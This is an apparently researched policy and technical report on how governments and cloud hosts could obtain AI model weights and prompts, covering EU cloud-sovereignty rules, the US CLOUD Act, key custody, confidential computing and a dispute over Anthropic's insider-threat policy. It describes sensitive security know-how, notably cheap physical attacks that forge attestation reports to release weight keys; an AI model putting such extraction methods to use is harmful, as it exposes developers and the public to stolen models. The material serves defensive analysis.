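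At the same level, European providers must also keep any foreign subsidiaries legally, technically and organisationally separate from the parent. This would make it much harder for US prosecutors to reach OVHcloud's French files through its American subsidiary.

Member states would decide which activities need which level. Each assessment must consider the sensitivity of the data, the risk of unlawful access and the effect of an interruption on public order, according to *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026). If an authority finds its current provider too risky, it has twelve months to move. Ruohonen and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably estimate how long such a move takes.

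They also suggest a way to put a number on the risk of using a particular cloud provider:

risk = α × β × ζ × ρ × I

Here α is the share of a system's components that run in the provider's cloud, β is the difficulty of leaving, ζ is how far foreign law applies, ρ is the probability of an incident and I is its impact. Each lies between 0 and 1, and Ruohonen and colleagues consider a β above 0.9 reasonable for Europe's dependence on American providers. Under the formula, a customer can reduce its risk to zero by running everything on its own machines. But α is a poor measure for AI because it counts every component equally. If a system has 50 components and only the model runs in the cloud, α is 0.02, even though the model may be the only component worth taking.

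One of the proposal's exceptions, in Article 30, lets an authority choose a provider below the required level if no adequate or reasonable alternative exists. Propp thinks this could allow authorities to choose the big American providers, as happened with the Health Data Hub.

Article 18 lets the Commission approve foreign countries whose companies could then qualify for level 3. According to Propp, the EU must have decided that an approved country protects personal data adequately. The country also must not require providers to give its government access to data that Article 32 of the Data Act protects, or force them to interrupt their services. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* adds that the country must give European cloud companies equivalent access to its public contracts.

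The United States has an adequacy decision for commercial transfers, but it would have trouble meeting the other conditions. Nine days after the Commission published its proposal, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models, the kind of interruption Article 18 is meant to exclude. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the proposal, said the CLOUD Act makes it difficult for American companies to reach level 3.

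Critics disagree about how much the law would change. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, calls the proposal discriminatory, an objection Peters (2026) sets out in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. By contrast, Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open European alternative. The Commission's estimates make both reactions understandable. American-owned companies could still compete for about 90 percent of contracts if they met the conditions, but they would lose most of the rest because of their nationality.

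The Council, where the member states negotiate, is aiming for the proposal to be adopted in the last quarter of 2027, so member states and the Parliament still have time to change its levels and exceptions. The Council's progress report says the law should keep most of the market open to like-minded partners. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while most critics are from outside the EU.

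Even if the proposal passes unchanged, it will not directly protect a private developer's weights, because it mainly governs public purchasing. However, Inside Global Tech notes that companies in sectors such as energy, health care and transport may carry out the same risk assessments, and that the Commission could later require some of them to. An AI company that sells to hospitals might then have to move its models to a higher-level provider to keep its customers.

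### Washington's objections and Europe's reply

The US State Department has campaigned against such rules all year. In an 18 February 2026 cable, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that foreign data-sovereignty efforts would "disrupt global data flows, increase costs and cybersecurity risks" and limit AI and cloud services, according to PYMNTS. He told diplomats to oppose requirements to keep data in a particular country. CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) adds that they were to promote as an alternative the forum on cross-border privacy rules that the United States, Japan, Canada and others set up in 2022.

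He extended the argument to AI in his July cable about the supposed "kill switch". The Jerusalem Post reports that he told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe attempts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources.

The November cable was about the CLOUD Act itself. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026) summarises its three main points: US law has safeguards such as judicial review, many other countries have similar powers, and the Act is not comparable to China's data laws. Rubio named SecNumCloud, the EU proposal and debates in Malaysia as threats to American companies. He warned that objections to the Act could be written into "binding rules, certification schemes, and public tenders".

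Much of this is accurate, and the February cable's security argument is somewhat persuasive for AI models. If every country required a local copy of a model's weights, the developer would have to protect many more copies, some of them in places with weaker security. Propp also mentions, in Washington's favour, that foreign companies can qualify for the highest level of FedRAMP, the US government's system for approving cloud services, whereas levels 3 and 4 of the EU proposal would shut most of them out.

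But none of these arguments gives a European government a say when a US court orders data from its territory. Similar powers in other countries are also little reassurance to a customer whose data is subject to both French and American orders.

European governments worry about depending on American providers as well as about US access to data. Inside Global Tech cites the European Commission's estimate that European providers' share of the region's cloud market fell from about 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022. Propp traces much of the recent distrust to the sanctions the United States imposed in February 2025 on senior officials of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to Visa, Mastercard and American online services such as Amazon and Airbnb. The sanctions had nothing to do with the CLOUD Act, but they persuaded many Europeans that Washington would use their dependence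 on American companies against them.

By June 2026, Propp reports, the Dutch government had blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, citing the CLOUD Act as a reason. Solvinity is a Dutch company that runs the platform behind DigiD, the login that Dutch residents use for public services.

Stopping the sale of Solvinity was probably a more effective use of state power than a blocking rule. Under Dutch ownership, Solvinity could store the data without an American parent that US prosecutors could order to produce it. The sale would have given it such a parent, and Dutch law could not then have stopped a US court from giving the new owner orders. Model weights would be exposed in the same way if an American company bought a European AI host. A developer should therefore insist on a contract that lets it leave, and requires the host to delete its files, before a change of ownership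 takes effect. Takeover controls cannot help customers of hosts that American companies already own.

Commercial interests influence both sides. In his cables, Rubio openly defends American companies' sales. Propp cites OVHcloud's estimate that it needs 15 percent of Europe's public purchasing closed to foreign competition to reach a competitive size.

### A closed American model on a European host

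Choosing a European host protects a customer's AI workload only if the model's developer does not receive the data. Suppose a French ministry rents machines from a French company with no American business and runs software on them that sends prompts to an American developer. US authorities could order the developer to produce any prompts and answers it keeps, though the ministry's other files on the French machines would remain protected.

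The developer could instead install a copy of its model on the French host's machines, if it were willing to let the weights leave its own systems. If no prompts or logs went back to the developer, it would have no conversations to hand over. The ministry should check that none are sent back, because a developer may want usage records to detect misuse.

An American developer would still be subject to US orders, and prosecutors could subpoena the copy of the model weights it keeps in the United States. Storing another copy in France would not protect the weights from those prosecutors, and it might give French authorities a way to obtain them. For such a developer, a European sovereign cloud therefore mainly protects customers' data.

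The US government could also stop the developer from supporting the installed model. The machines in France could keep running it, but the ministry would receive no new versions or fixes. The contract might also let the developer withdraw permission to use the model.

If the ministry uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it can keep its own copy on a French host or in its own building. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that running a model takes fewer resources than training one, and that a small language model can run on an ordinary computer. The developer never sees the prompts and cannot switch off a copy that the ministry already has, so a US order to the developer would produce nothing about the ministry's use of the model.

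The original weights are public, so nobody needs a warrant to get them. The ministry has to protect its prompts, the model's answers and any version it has fine-tuned on its own data. In return, it may have to accept a less capable model, and it must find and fix the model's faults itself.

Because the Berlin start-up from the earlier example fine-tuned a public model, it could move its version from the American host to a German one with no American business. US prosecutors could then no longer get the weights by serving a warrant on the host. They would have to use the treaty with Germany or subpoena the start-up itself.

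## Can encryption leave the host with nothing useful to hand over?

If a developer only stores its weights with a host and keeps the encryption keys elsewhere, the host can hand over only an unreadable file and some account records. This is much harder when the host's machines also run the model, because a processor needs the unencrypted weights to compute an answer. Confidential computing, which isolates a program and encrypts its data while the program runs, solves most of that problem. But in 2025 researchers defeated it with less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to a server, which hosts always have. Encryption also does not stop a government from ordering the developer to decrypt the weights.

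### Where the weights are readable

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte. Suppose a developer trains such a model on its own machines and rents a host's machines to serve customers.

When training ends, the developer has a readable copy of the model's weights and probably several backups. Its staff, or a thief who broke into its systems, could copy any of them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, warns that insecure backups may defeat any later effort to keep the weights secret.

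The developer then sends the file to the host over an encrypted connection, which protects it from eavesdroppers in transit but not from the machine that receives it. Unless the developer encrypted the file beforehand, the host's storage service briefly handles readable weights before it encrypts them and writes them to disk. After that, anyone who copies the file from the disk also needs the key to read it.

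To start the service, a server fetches the file, decrypts it into main memory and passes the weights to its AI accelerators, usually NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the computing. On an ordinary cloud server, the weights are readable in main memory and on the connection to the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) note in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that someone could read them there with physical access to the machine, or with control of the host's operating system or the software that divides the machine among customers.

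One terabyte of weights does not fit on a single GPU. NVIDIA's B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the developer would need at least six and would probably rent a server with eight. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the weights stay unencrypted in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. A popular model would run on many such servers, with a full copy on each.

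Disk encryption protects a model in storage but not one in use. In theory, a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the methods for doing this too immature for large AI models.

### Who holds the keys

A developer can leave the keys to the host, manage them through the host's key service, or keep them outside the host's systems altogether.

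| Arrangement | How it works | What the host could produce under an order for stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Host-managed keys | The host creates the keys and uses them automatically | Readable weights |
| Customer-managed keys in the host's system | The developer decides who may use a key; the host's key service stores it and does the decrypting | Encrypted weights, or readable ones if the host can override the developer's rules |
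| Keys held outside the host | The developer encrypts the file before uploading it and keeps the key | Encrypted weights, with the file's name, size and dates |

Host-managed encryption mainly guards against stolen or discarded disks. It does not protect the developer against an order to the host, because the host can read the weights.

It is less clear how much customer-managed keys help. AWS says they are "inaccessible to AWS" and that encrypted content is useless without them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a host running the key service "essentially has access to it", both in the data centre and over the network, and could bypass the customer's rules. Both descriptions may be accurate. A host can design its service so that no employee can extract a key, but the service must still use the key whenever it receives a request from the developer's servers, and the host runs the system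 that checks whether requests are genuine. An order for stored data would probably get only what the host can already read. To get more, a government would have to compel the host to override the rules, which is an order for technical help and needs a different legal basis.

Holding the keys outside the host gives stored data the best protection. The developer can also destroy the key to make every encrypted copy useless, including any that a government has already taken, although destroying it after learning of an investigation could be a crime. But an agency can keep the encrypted file in case it gets the key later or somebody finds a way to break the encryption.

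Some hosts sell a service that requires an outside key service to approve each use of a key, but the host's own systems then decrypt the file. The developer can cut off access at any time, but until then the host handles readable weights, so this is weaker than encrypting the file before uploading it.

None of these arrangements protects the weights while an ordinary server is running the model. Even a developer that keeps the key in its own office has to send the key or the decrypted weights to the host's machine before the model can run.

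### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing lets a customer run a program on a host's machine without letting the host see inside the program. Server processors from Intel and AMD can run a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares the hardware with others) in encrypted memory, using keys that the host's operating system never has. NVIDIA's GPUs extend this protection to what runs on them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that the GPUs cannot provide it alone, so a break in the processor's protection also exposes what is on the GPU.

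In the example, the developer would use it as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the file with the host.
2. The host starts an isolated virtual machine that contains software the developer has approved.
3. The processor and the GPUs each produce a signed report of their state. The processor's report includes a digital fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine. This step is called attestation. Each GPU's signing key derives from a secret that NVIDIA builds into the chip at manufacture.
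4. The developer's key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the approved version.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted connection.

The host never has a readable file, so an order for stored data would produce only an encrypted one. If a government made the host add code that copies the weights, the software's fingerprint would change and the key service would refuse to release the key. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes such a system, in which the host decides only whether the model runs. The host can still switch the service off, so confidential computing would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

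The protection depends on who runs the key service and who writes the software. If the host runs the key service, it may be able to release the key to itself. If the host builds the software, the developer cannot be sure it does not leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that both sides inspect the source code and that each be able to build an identical copy of the program from it. The key service must also stop accepting old versions with known flaws, or an attacker could run one to get the key.

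Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 leaves this memory unprotected and that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it. Jain and colleagues say both generations restrict who can read the memory but do not encrypt it. Gu and colleagues found that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while the chip works on them, but they tested only the H100. A developer should assume that the weights are readable in GPU memory. Reading them directly would probably require opening the chip's packaging, which Gu and colleagues describe as difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

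A one-terabyte model has a further weakness because its GPUs must constantly exchange data. The H100 does not encrypt the direct links between GPUs, while Blackwell does. But *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, the host runs the software that controls these links, and the customer cannot yet verify it through attestation. The customer therefore has to trust the host to route the traffic correctly, though encryption should limit what a misrouted message reveals.

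### Supported hardware and the cost in speed

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three generations of GPUs that support confidential computing: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit, and the rack would easily hold the example model. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud and Nebius among the hosts adopting the technology.

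AWS says its Nitro design gives its staff no technical means of reading customers' running machines. The security company NCC Group has reviewed the design, and AWS includes the restriction in its service terms. But customers have to trust AWS for this protection, and AWS is also the company that receives the government's orders. With a chip from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, a company other than the host vouches for the hardware, though all three are American.

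Three studies from 2026 compare the same hardware with the protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two small models on Google Cloud.

| Study | Hardware | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15–17% at a fixed rate of requests |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–27% on busy servers; about 1% under a light load |
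| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | 1–3% with well-tuned software; 30–40% with standard software |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent. Their figures differ from the table's because they divide the drop in speed by the slower speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed. Wang and colleagues advise operators to start with 15 to 25 percent spare capacity.

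Most of the variation seems to come from software. Yin and Wang found that the B300 ran basic calculations at 99.8 percent of normal speed, so almost all the loss came from moving data between the processor and the GPU. In one test, changing a single setting recovered 57 percent of the lost speed. Loading a model of 59 gibibytes (about 63 gigabytes) took 287 seconds with standard software and about 8 seconds with a loader they designed for the purpose. At those rates, one terabyte would take about 75 minutes with the standard software and a little over two minutes with their loader, though eight GPUs could share the work.

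The lowest figures deserve some caution because Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, as do Yin and Wang. None of the three studies tested a model with a trillion weights. The closest was Asad and Grunseid's 397-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, which lost about 11 percent with the shortest prompts they tried and about 2 percent with the longest. Their 229-billion-weight model lost about 14 percent with short answers and about 3 percent with long ones. A developer serving the example model might reasonably expect to lose between 2 and 14 percent once its engineers have tuned the software.

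The delay that confidential computing adds is a small drawback when protecting a frontier model, but few companies seem to accept it. Jain and colleagues write that, because of this delay, most AI services still run without confidential computing. If so, most hosts could technically read the weights they run today.

### Attackers with physical access

Confidential computing is designed to protect data even if the host controls all the other software on the machine. But processor makers do not promise that their chips will resist every attack by someone who can open the machine.

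In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted the secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports, which let them forge reports. The machine was fully up to date according to Intel's own checks. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection.

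The forged reports matter most for model weights. A host that could forge one might get the developer's key service to send the key to an unprotected machine, and could then copy the weights. The developer's records would show a normal machine start-up.

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not offering a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no software update could fix the weakness in current processors. They conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

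*TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that a real remedy needs new hardware, but points out that these attacks require someone to install a device in the machine, so a guarded data centre resists them better. Guarding offers much less reassurance about compelled access than about theft, because the host employs the guards and the technicians. Some services now check that a machine is in a known data centre or accept only chips from an approved list, but neither check helps a developer that worries about the data centre's owner or the government of the country it is in.

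An American court would probably hesitate to order a host's technicians to attack their own equipment, but officials in a country with weaker legal limits could take over the building and attack the equipment themselves. Confidential computing therefore makes stealing the weights from a data centre in the Gulf harder, but not impossible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2024 RAND report that recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attacks for the most dangerous models. Intel's and AMD's current processors do not meet that standard.

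Some attacks do not need physical access. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google found that a malicious host might infer sensitive data from outside the isolated machine. Intel responded in its *TDXRay* (2026) announcement that software inside the machine can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidance. The researchers say on their TDXRay website that they notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Inferring fragments of data is very different from copying a terabyte of model weights, so users' prompts seem more exposed.

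### Prompts and logs in a managed service

Cohere's *Security Model* says that in a conventional managed service, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory, including customers' prompts, and the company that operates the service could also gain access to prompts and answers.

Confidential computing may protect the weights in such a service and still leave the prompts readable to the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs. In the simpler one, the host decrypts each prompt when it arrives and forwards it to the isolated machine. The host could keep copies of the prompts and would have to hand over any it kept. In the other, the customer's software checks the attestation report and encrypts the prompt so that only the isolated machine can decrypt it. The answer also returns encrypted.

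Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells a service of the more protective kind called *Model Vault Encrypted*. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, it runs models in isolated machines with Intel's attestation service. This is meant to prevent anyone but the customer, including Cohere, from reading prompts or answers while the model is working. It does not protect a chat history that the customer's own application saves elsewhere.

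The host still needs records for billing, such as who used the model, when and how much. US investigators can obtain these with a section 2703(d) order even if the prompts are encrypted. Other logs may contain the prompts themselves, for example if the operator records them to investigate faults or detect misuse. NVIDIA therefore advises operators to keep prompts and answers out of logs. However, a developer that cannot read prompts will find it harder to notice someone using its model for a cyberattack. It could run automatic checks inside the isolated machine, but its staff could not examine a suspicious conversation.

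The same technology could let customers run a closed model on their own machines. NVIDIA proposes a design in which the developer keeps sole control of the weights while the customer decides what data goes in and what the system logs. A French ministry could then use an American model without sending its prompts to the developer, and the developer would not have to trust the ministry with the weights. But the ministry would have physical access to the machines, so the developer would have to accept the risk of physical attack that *TEE.fail* revealed.

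### When a government orders decryption

A host that cannot decrypt a file can truthfully say so in court, but it must still hand over the encrypted file, the account records and any keys it has that the order covers. Whether it must do more depends on the law that authorizes the order.

Section 2713 of the Stored Communications Act (SCA) does not mention encryption. AWS says the CLOUD Act gave law enforcement no new authority to make providers decrypt communications, and that AWS can answer an order only where it is technically able to. Both statements fit the text of the Act. But they would not help a host that controls both the encrypted weights and the keys to decrypt them. A court would probably expect that host to deliver a readable copy.

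Prosecutors would need another power, most likely the All Writs Act, to make the host remove a protection it cannot already bypass. A court might order the host to change a setting in its key service, since that takes little work. An order to write new software that defeats the isolation would be much more like the FBI's demand to Apple. Under a 1994 wiretap law, telephone companies need not decrypt a customer's communications unless they supplied the encryption and have the information needed to undo it, but no similar rule covers cloud storage.

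Intelligence agencies have a broader power, because a section 702 directive obliges the provider to help collect the data. A directive could not target an American developer, but a foreign developer whose model had military uses might have to consider the risk of one.

Executive agreements leave decryption to each country's own law. The U.S. Congress does not allow the agreements to require that providers be able to decrypt data, or to stop providers from decrypting it. An American host that receives a British order under the U.S.-UK agreement must therefore check British law to find out whether it has to decrypt.

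British law goes further than the CLOUD Act. Besides issuing notices like the one Britain gave Apple, the authorities can use the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 to require someone who has a key to decrypt data or, in some circumstances, surrender the key. Refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. Australian agencies can make a company use a decryption tool it already has. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation requires hosts to hand over encrypted data but does not require them to decrypt it.

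All these rules matter less when a government can give orders to the developer. A US court can order an American developer to produce readable weights even if the key is in Zurich, because the developer controls both the weights and the key. The developer cannot refuse by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, which the Supreme Court has denied to corporations since 1906.

A foreign developer gains much more from holding its own keys. Suppose the Berlin start-up from the earlier example had encrypted its weights before storing them with the American host. The prosecutors could still get the file with a warrant, but they could not open it. If the start-up had no ties to the United States, the prosecutors would have to ask Germany for help, and a German authority would examine the request.

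A developer might also try to remove its own access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for the most dangerous models, either by training inside an isolated environment or by destroying the readable copy once the encrypted one is ready. This is meant to stop theft, but the developer could also tell a court that it has no readable copy. That argument would be weak if the developer still approves new versions of the software that handles the weights, because a court might order it to approve one that releases them.

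An American developer has good reason to keep the keys itself, even if it would eventually have to comply. If its host can read the weights, the government may be able to get a copy by serving a secret warrant on the host. If only the developer can decrypt them, the government normally has to approach the developer, which then has a chance to object.

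## How should compelled access change the division of weight-security duties?

Because governments can compel access, the developer should take on more of the security duties, above all holding the encryption keys and deciding which models to place in which countries. A host that can read the weights cannot promise to keep them from a court. The host should keep the duties only it can perform, such as contesting orders it receives and telling the developer about them. A government that takes a copy of the weights should have to guard it as strictly as the developer did. This division is a proposal, not current practice. Companies have written their security standards mainly to prevent theft, so applying them to lawful orders takes some inference.

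### The usual split

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The host secures the buildings, the hardware and the base software that divides machines among customers. The customer secures its data, its keys and its staff's access. For model weights, the host guards against the theft of a drive, and the developer guards against someone logging in with an engineer's stolen password. If the host runs the model as a managed service, it also secures the operating system and the software that loads the weights.

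Dividing security duties between the cloud host and its customer works well against outsiders. Both companies want to keep them out, and after a breach they can work out whose controls failed. A lawful order for the weights requires the host to act against its customer's wishes. The host's technicians copy the weights using the access they already have for their normal work, then deliver them to the government. Every control and log works as designed, so there is no failure to investigate. The host has still met its security duties, and a nondisclosure order may oblige it to conceal what it did.

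The usual measures do little against compelled access, as Anthropic's published controls show. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten notable protections for model weights, several of which restrict its own employees or a thief using their accounts. A second employee must approve access to weights, only approved company devices can connect to the systems that contain them, and privileged users must log in again every hour. An Amazon technician who copies a disk under a warrant doesn't have to pass any of these checks. Other controls, such as the ban on writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter, use policy software that the cloud host operates.

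Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. At 10 gigabits per second, one terabyte of weights could be copied out in about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, it would take about 22 hours, which gives the company time to notice. But the limit would probably not slow down a cloud provider that copies the file from its own storage inside the building.

### Is lawful access a security threat?

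Many lawyers would say that compelled access should not change the division of duties. Courts in a democracy have the authority to demand evidence, a judge checks each warrant, and the host can object. Disclosures also appear to be rare, based on Microsoft's figures for Azure. A developer that built its systems to defeat every order would also defeat investigations into its own fraud. And a state may have good reasons to examine a model it suspects has dangerous abilities.

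An American agency that only wants to use a powerful model has easier options than a warrant. Anthropic already supplies versions of Claude for national-security work through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need a security clearance, and Anthropic said in its February report that it does not currently monitor how they use the models.

The opposing case applies even if the government behaves well, because every copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Investigators might keep their copy in an evidence system designed for phones and laptops, with none of the protections Anthropic lists. Judges mostly supervise whether the government may take the data, and much less how it stores the data afterwards.

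Even agencies that are good at keeping secrets lose some of them. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that security researchers widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. Most police forces guard their files less well than the NSA does, and a stolen copy of a model with strong hacking abilities could do similar damage.

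Both arguments have merit because they are about different things. A warrant from an independent court is not an attack, and a developer should not treat the court as it would treat criminals. But any copy of the weights made under the order, the means of making it and the people who handle it all add to the chance of theft, so a developer's risk assessment should include them however good the government's reasons are. Where no independent body reviews the order, as in China, a developer may reasonably plan for it as it plans for theft by a state.

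### The breach of American wiretap systems

The best-known evidence about access channels comes from telephone networks. A 1994 US law requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecom companies and might have had access for months to the systems they use to handle these orders.

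The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed much of this in November. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine American telecom companies as victims. Officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps, although the FBI had complained for years that encryption blocked its investigations.

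The breach shows that a hostile state can get into systems that a company maintains for lawful access. But the hackers had broken into the companies' wider networks and may have found the wiretap systems from there, so the breach does not show that those systems were how they got in.

Only part of this lesson applies to model weights. Wiretap systems are permanent because phone companies must be ready for the next order. No known US law requires a host to keep a permanent way to extract customers' models, and a warrant for weights would normally mean copying a file once. The breach is therefore weak evidence against a single, well-handled warrant. It is much stronger evidence against standing arrangements, such as a British technical capability notice requiring a host to remain able to read what it stores, or the surveillance capabilities that Canada's Bill C-22 would let ministers require.

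A host that receives many orders may also create such a channel for its own convenience. Its engineers will want a tool that finds a customer's files, exports them and records who requested them. A foreign intelligence service would find both the tool and the records useful, since the records would show which models investigators had copied and which agencies held them.

A terabyte of model weights is harder to move unnoticed than a list of phone calls. But a copied model keeps working for anyone who has the machines to run it, while an intercepted call usually loses value over time and concerns a few people.

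### How security standards treat the host

The usual vocabulary for weight security comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, which defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professional hackers who take easy opportunities. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services. Level 5 is meant to withstand those services' highest-priority operations.

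These levels rank attackers by skill and resources, which makes them hard to apply to a court order. A county prosecutor with a valid warrant could obtain weights that an intelligence service would struggle to steal, because the host's staff would copy them for the prosecutor. But some measures for the higher levels help against both theft and court orders. If confidential computing keeps the host from reading the weights, it also limits what the host can hand over.

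A more recent RAND report examines how to make companies meet such standards, drawing on the rules that enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors. Developers have also written their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them, including those of the hosts Amazon and Microsoft. It describes weight security as measures to keep "unauthorized actors" from gaining access.

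In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for advanced AI that would count the "unauthorized exfiltration" of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. "Unauthorized" is ambiguous when a government copies weights under a valid warrant, because the warrant authorises the copying but the developer has not. A regulator would probably decide that such copying is not an incident. If thieves then took the agency's copy, that would surely be unauthorised, but the agency might be the only one to know. Rules of this kind should therefore require agencies, as well as developers, to report the loss of weights they hold.

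Anthropic's policy treats hosts as both possible victims and partners with security duties. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, known as ASL-3, that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It lists attacks on cloud providers among the ways a thief might reach Anthropic's weights, but its list of attackers does not name the hosts themselves. Anthropic required outside hosts to have security controls equivalent to its own, including logs of who did what, checks on software integrity and protection against the host's insiders.

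### The dispute over host executives

That omission led to a public argument in November 2025. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attackers. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force included "corporate espionage teams" among them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, pointed out that Anthropic's models run in ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could order that its staff be given almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and that the staff could then probably extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

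Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth attempting within a year. He was not sure whether good security at Anthropic was desirable, and his main concern was that the written commitment should mean something.

Much of the argument concerned a change made on 14 May 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a minor revision that excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the threats ASL-3 must stop. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights".

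Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every environment where the company runs its models, and that it had made no exceptions for clouds. According to Habryka, Clinton also said the May change answered the objection. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He cited a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support his broader reading, and he doubted that executives at these companies would ever approve such a theft.

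Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people. On that reading, the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people, while on Karnofsky's it could cover 2,000 to 3,000, most of them unknown to Anthropic. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to weights. He said he had been thinking of people with permission to access the weights themselves, and did not know why the footnote referred to systems that process weights. Habryka replied that, by that definition, an executive without such permission would not be a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion would not apply.

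Habryka read the text more accurately, since the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees" and Anthropic's ASL-3 document deals with attacks on cloud providers separately, under supply chains. Karnofsky made the stronger point about motive, because a host that stole a customer's model would be committing a serious crime and risking an enormous business. How easily a host's staff could extract the weights remains disputed. One participant pointed to AWS's Nitro design, which is meant to keep staff out, while *TEE.fail* shows that cheap equipment can defeat the protections in Intel and AMD processors.

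The dispute was only about theft by a host, so extending it to legal orders is an inference. But legal orders make Habryka's concern more pressing, because Karnofsky's point about motive doesn't apply to them. An executive who would never steal a customer's weights will normally obey a warrant for them, because the executive could be punished for refusing and the law protects the company if it complies.

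Anthropic has since rewritten the policy but has not clearly settled who counts as an insider. Its February 2026 risk report still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, and defines such insiders by their access to systems that process weights, without mentioning hosts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company's August report keeps the same exclusions. The report adds that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers, and that the number of ways in grows as Anthropic adds computing power from providers whose security is uneven. This unevenness seems at odds with Clinton's assurance that clouds are no different, although providers could all meet a minimum standard and still vary above it.

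In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of large research teams, but it does not commit to reaching that level alone. The policy also suggests that companies bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Such a regime could one day cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but they would still have to obey court orders.

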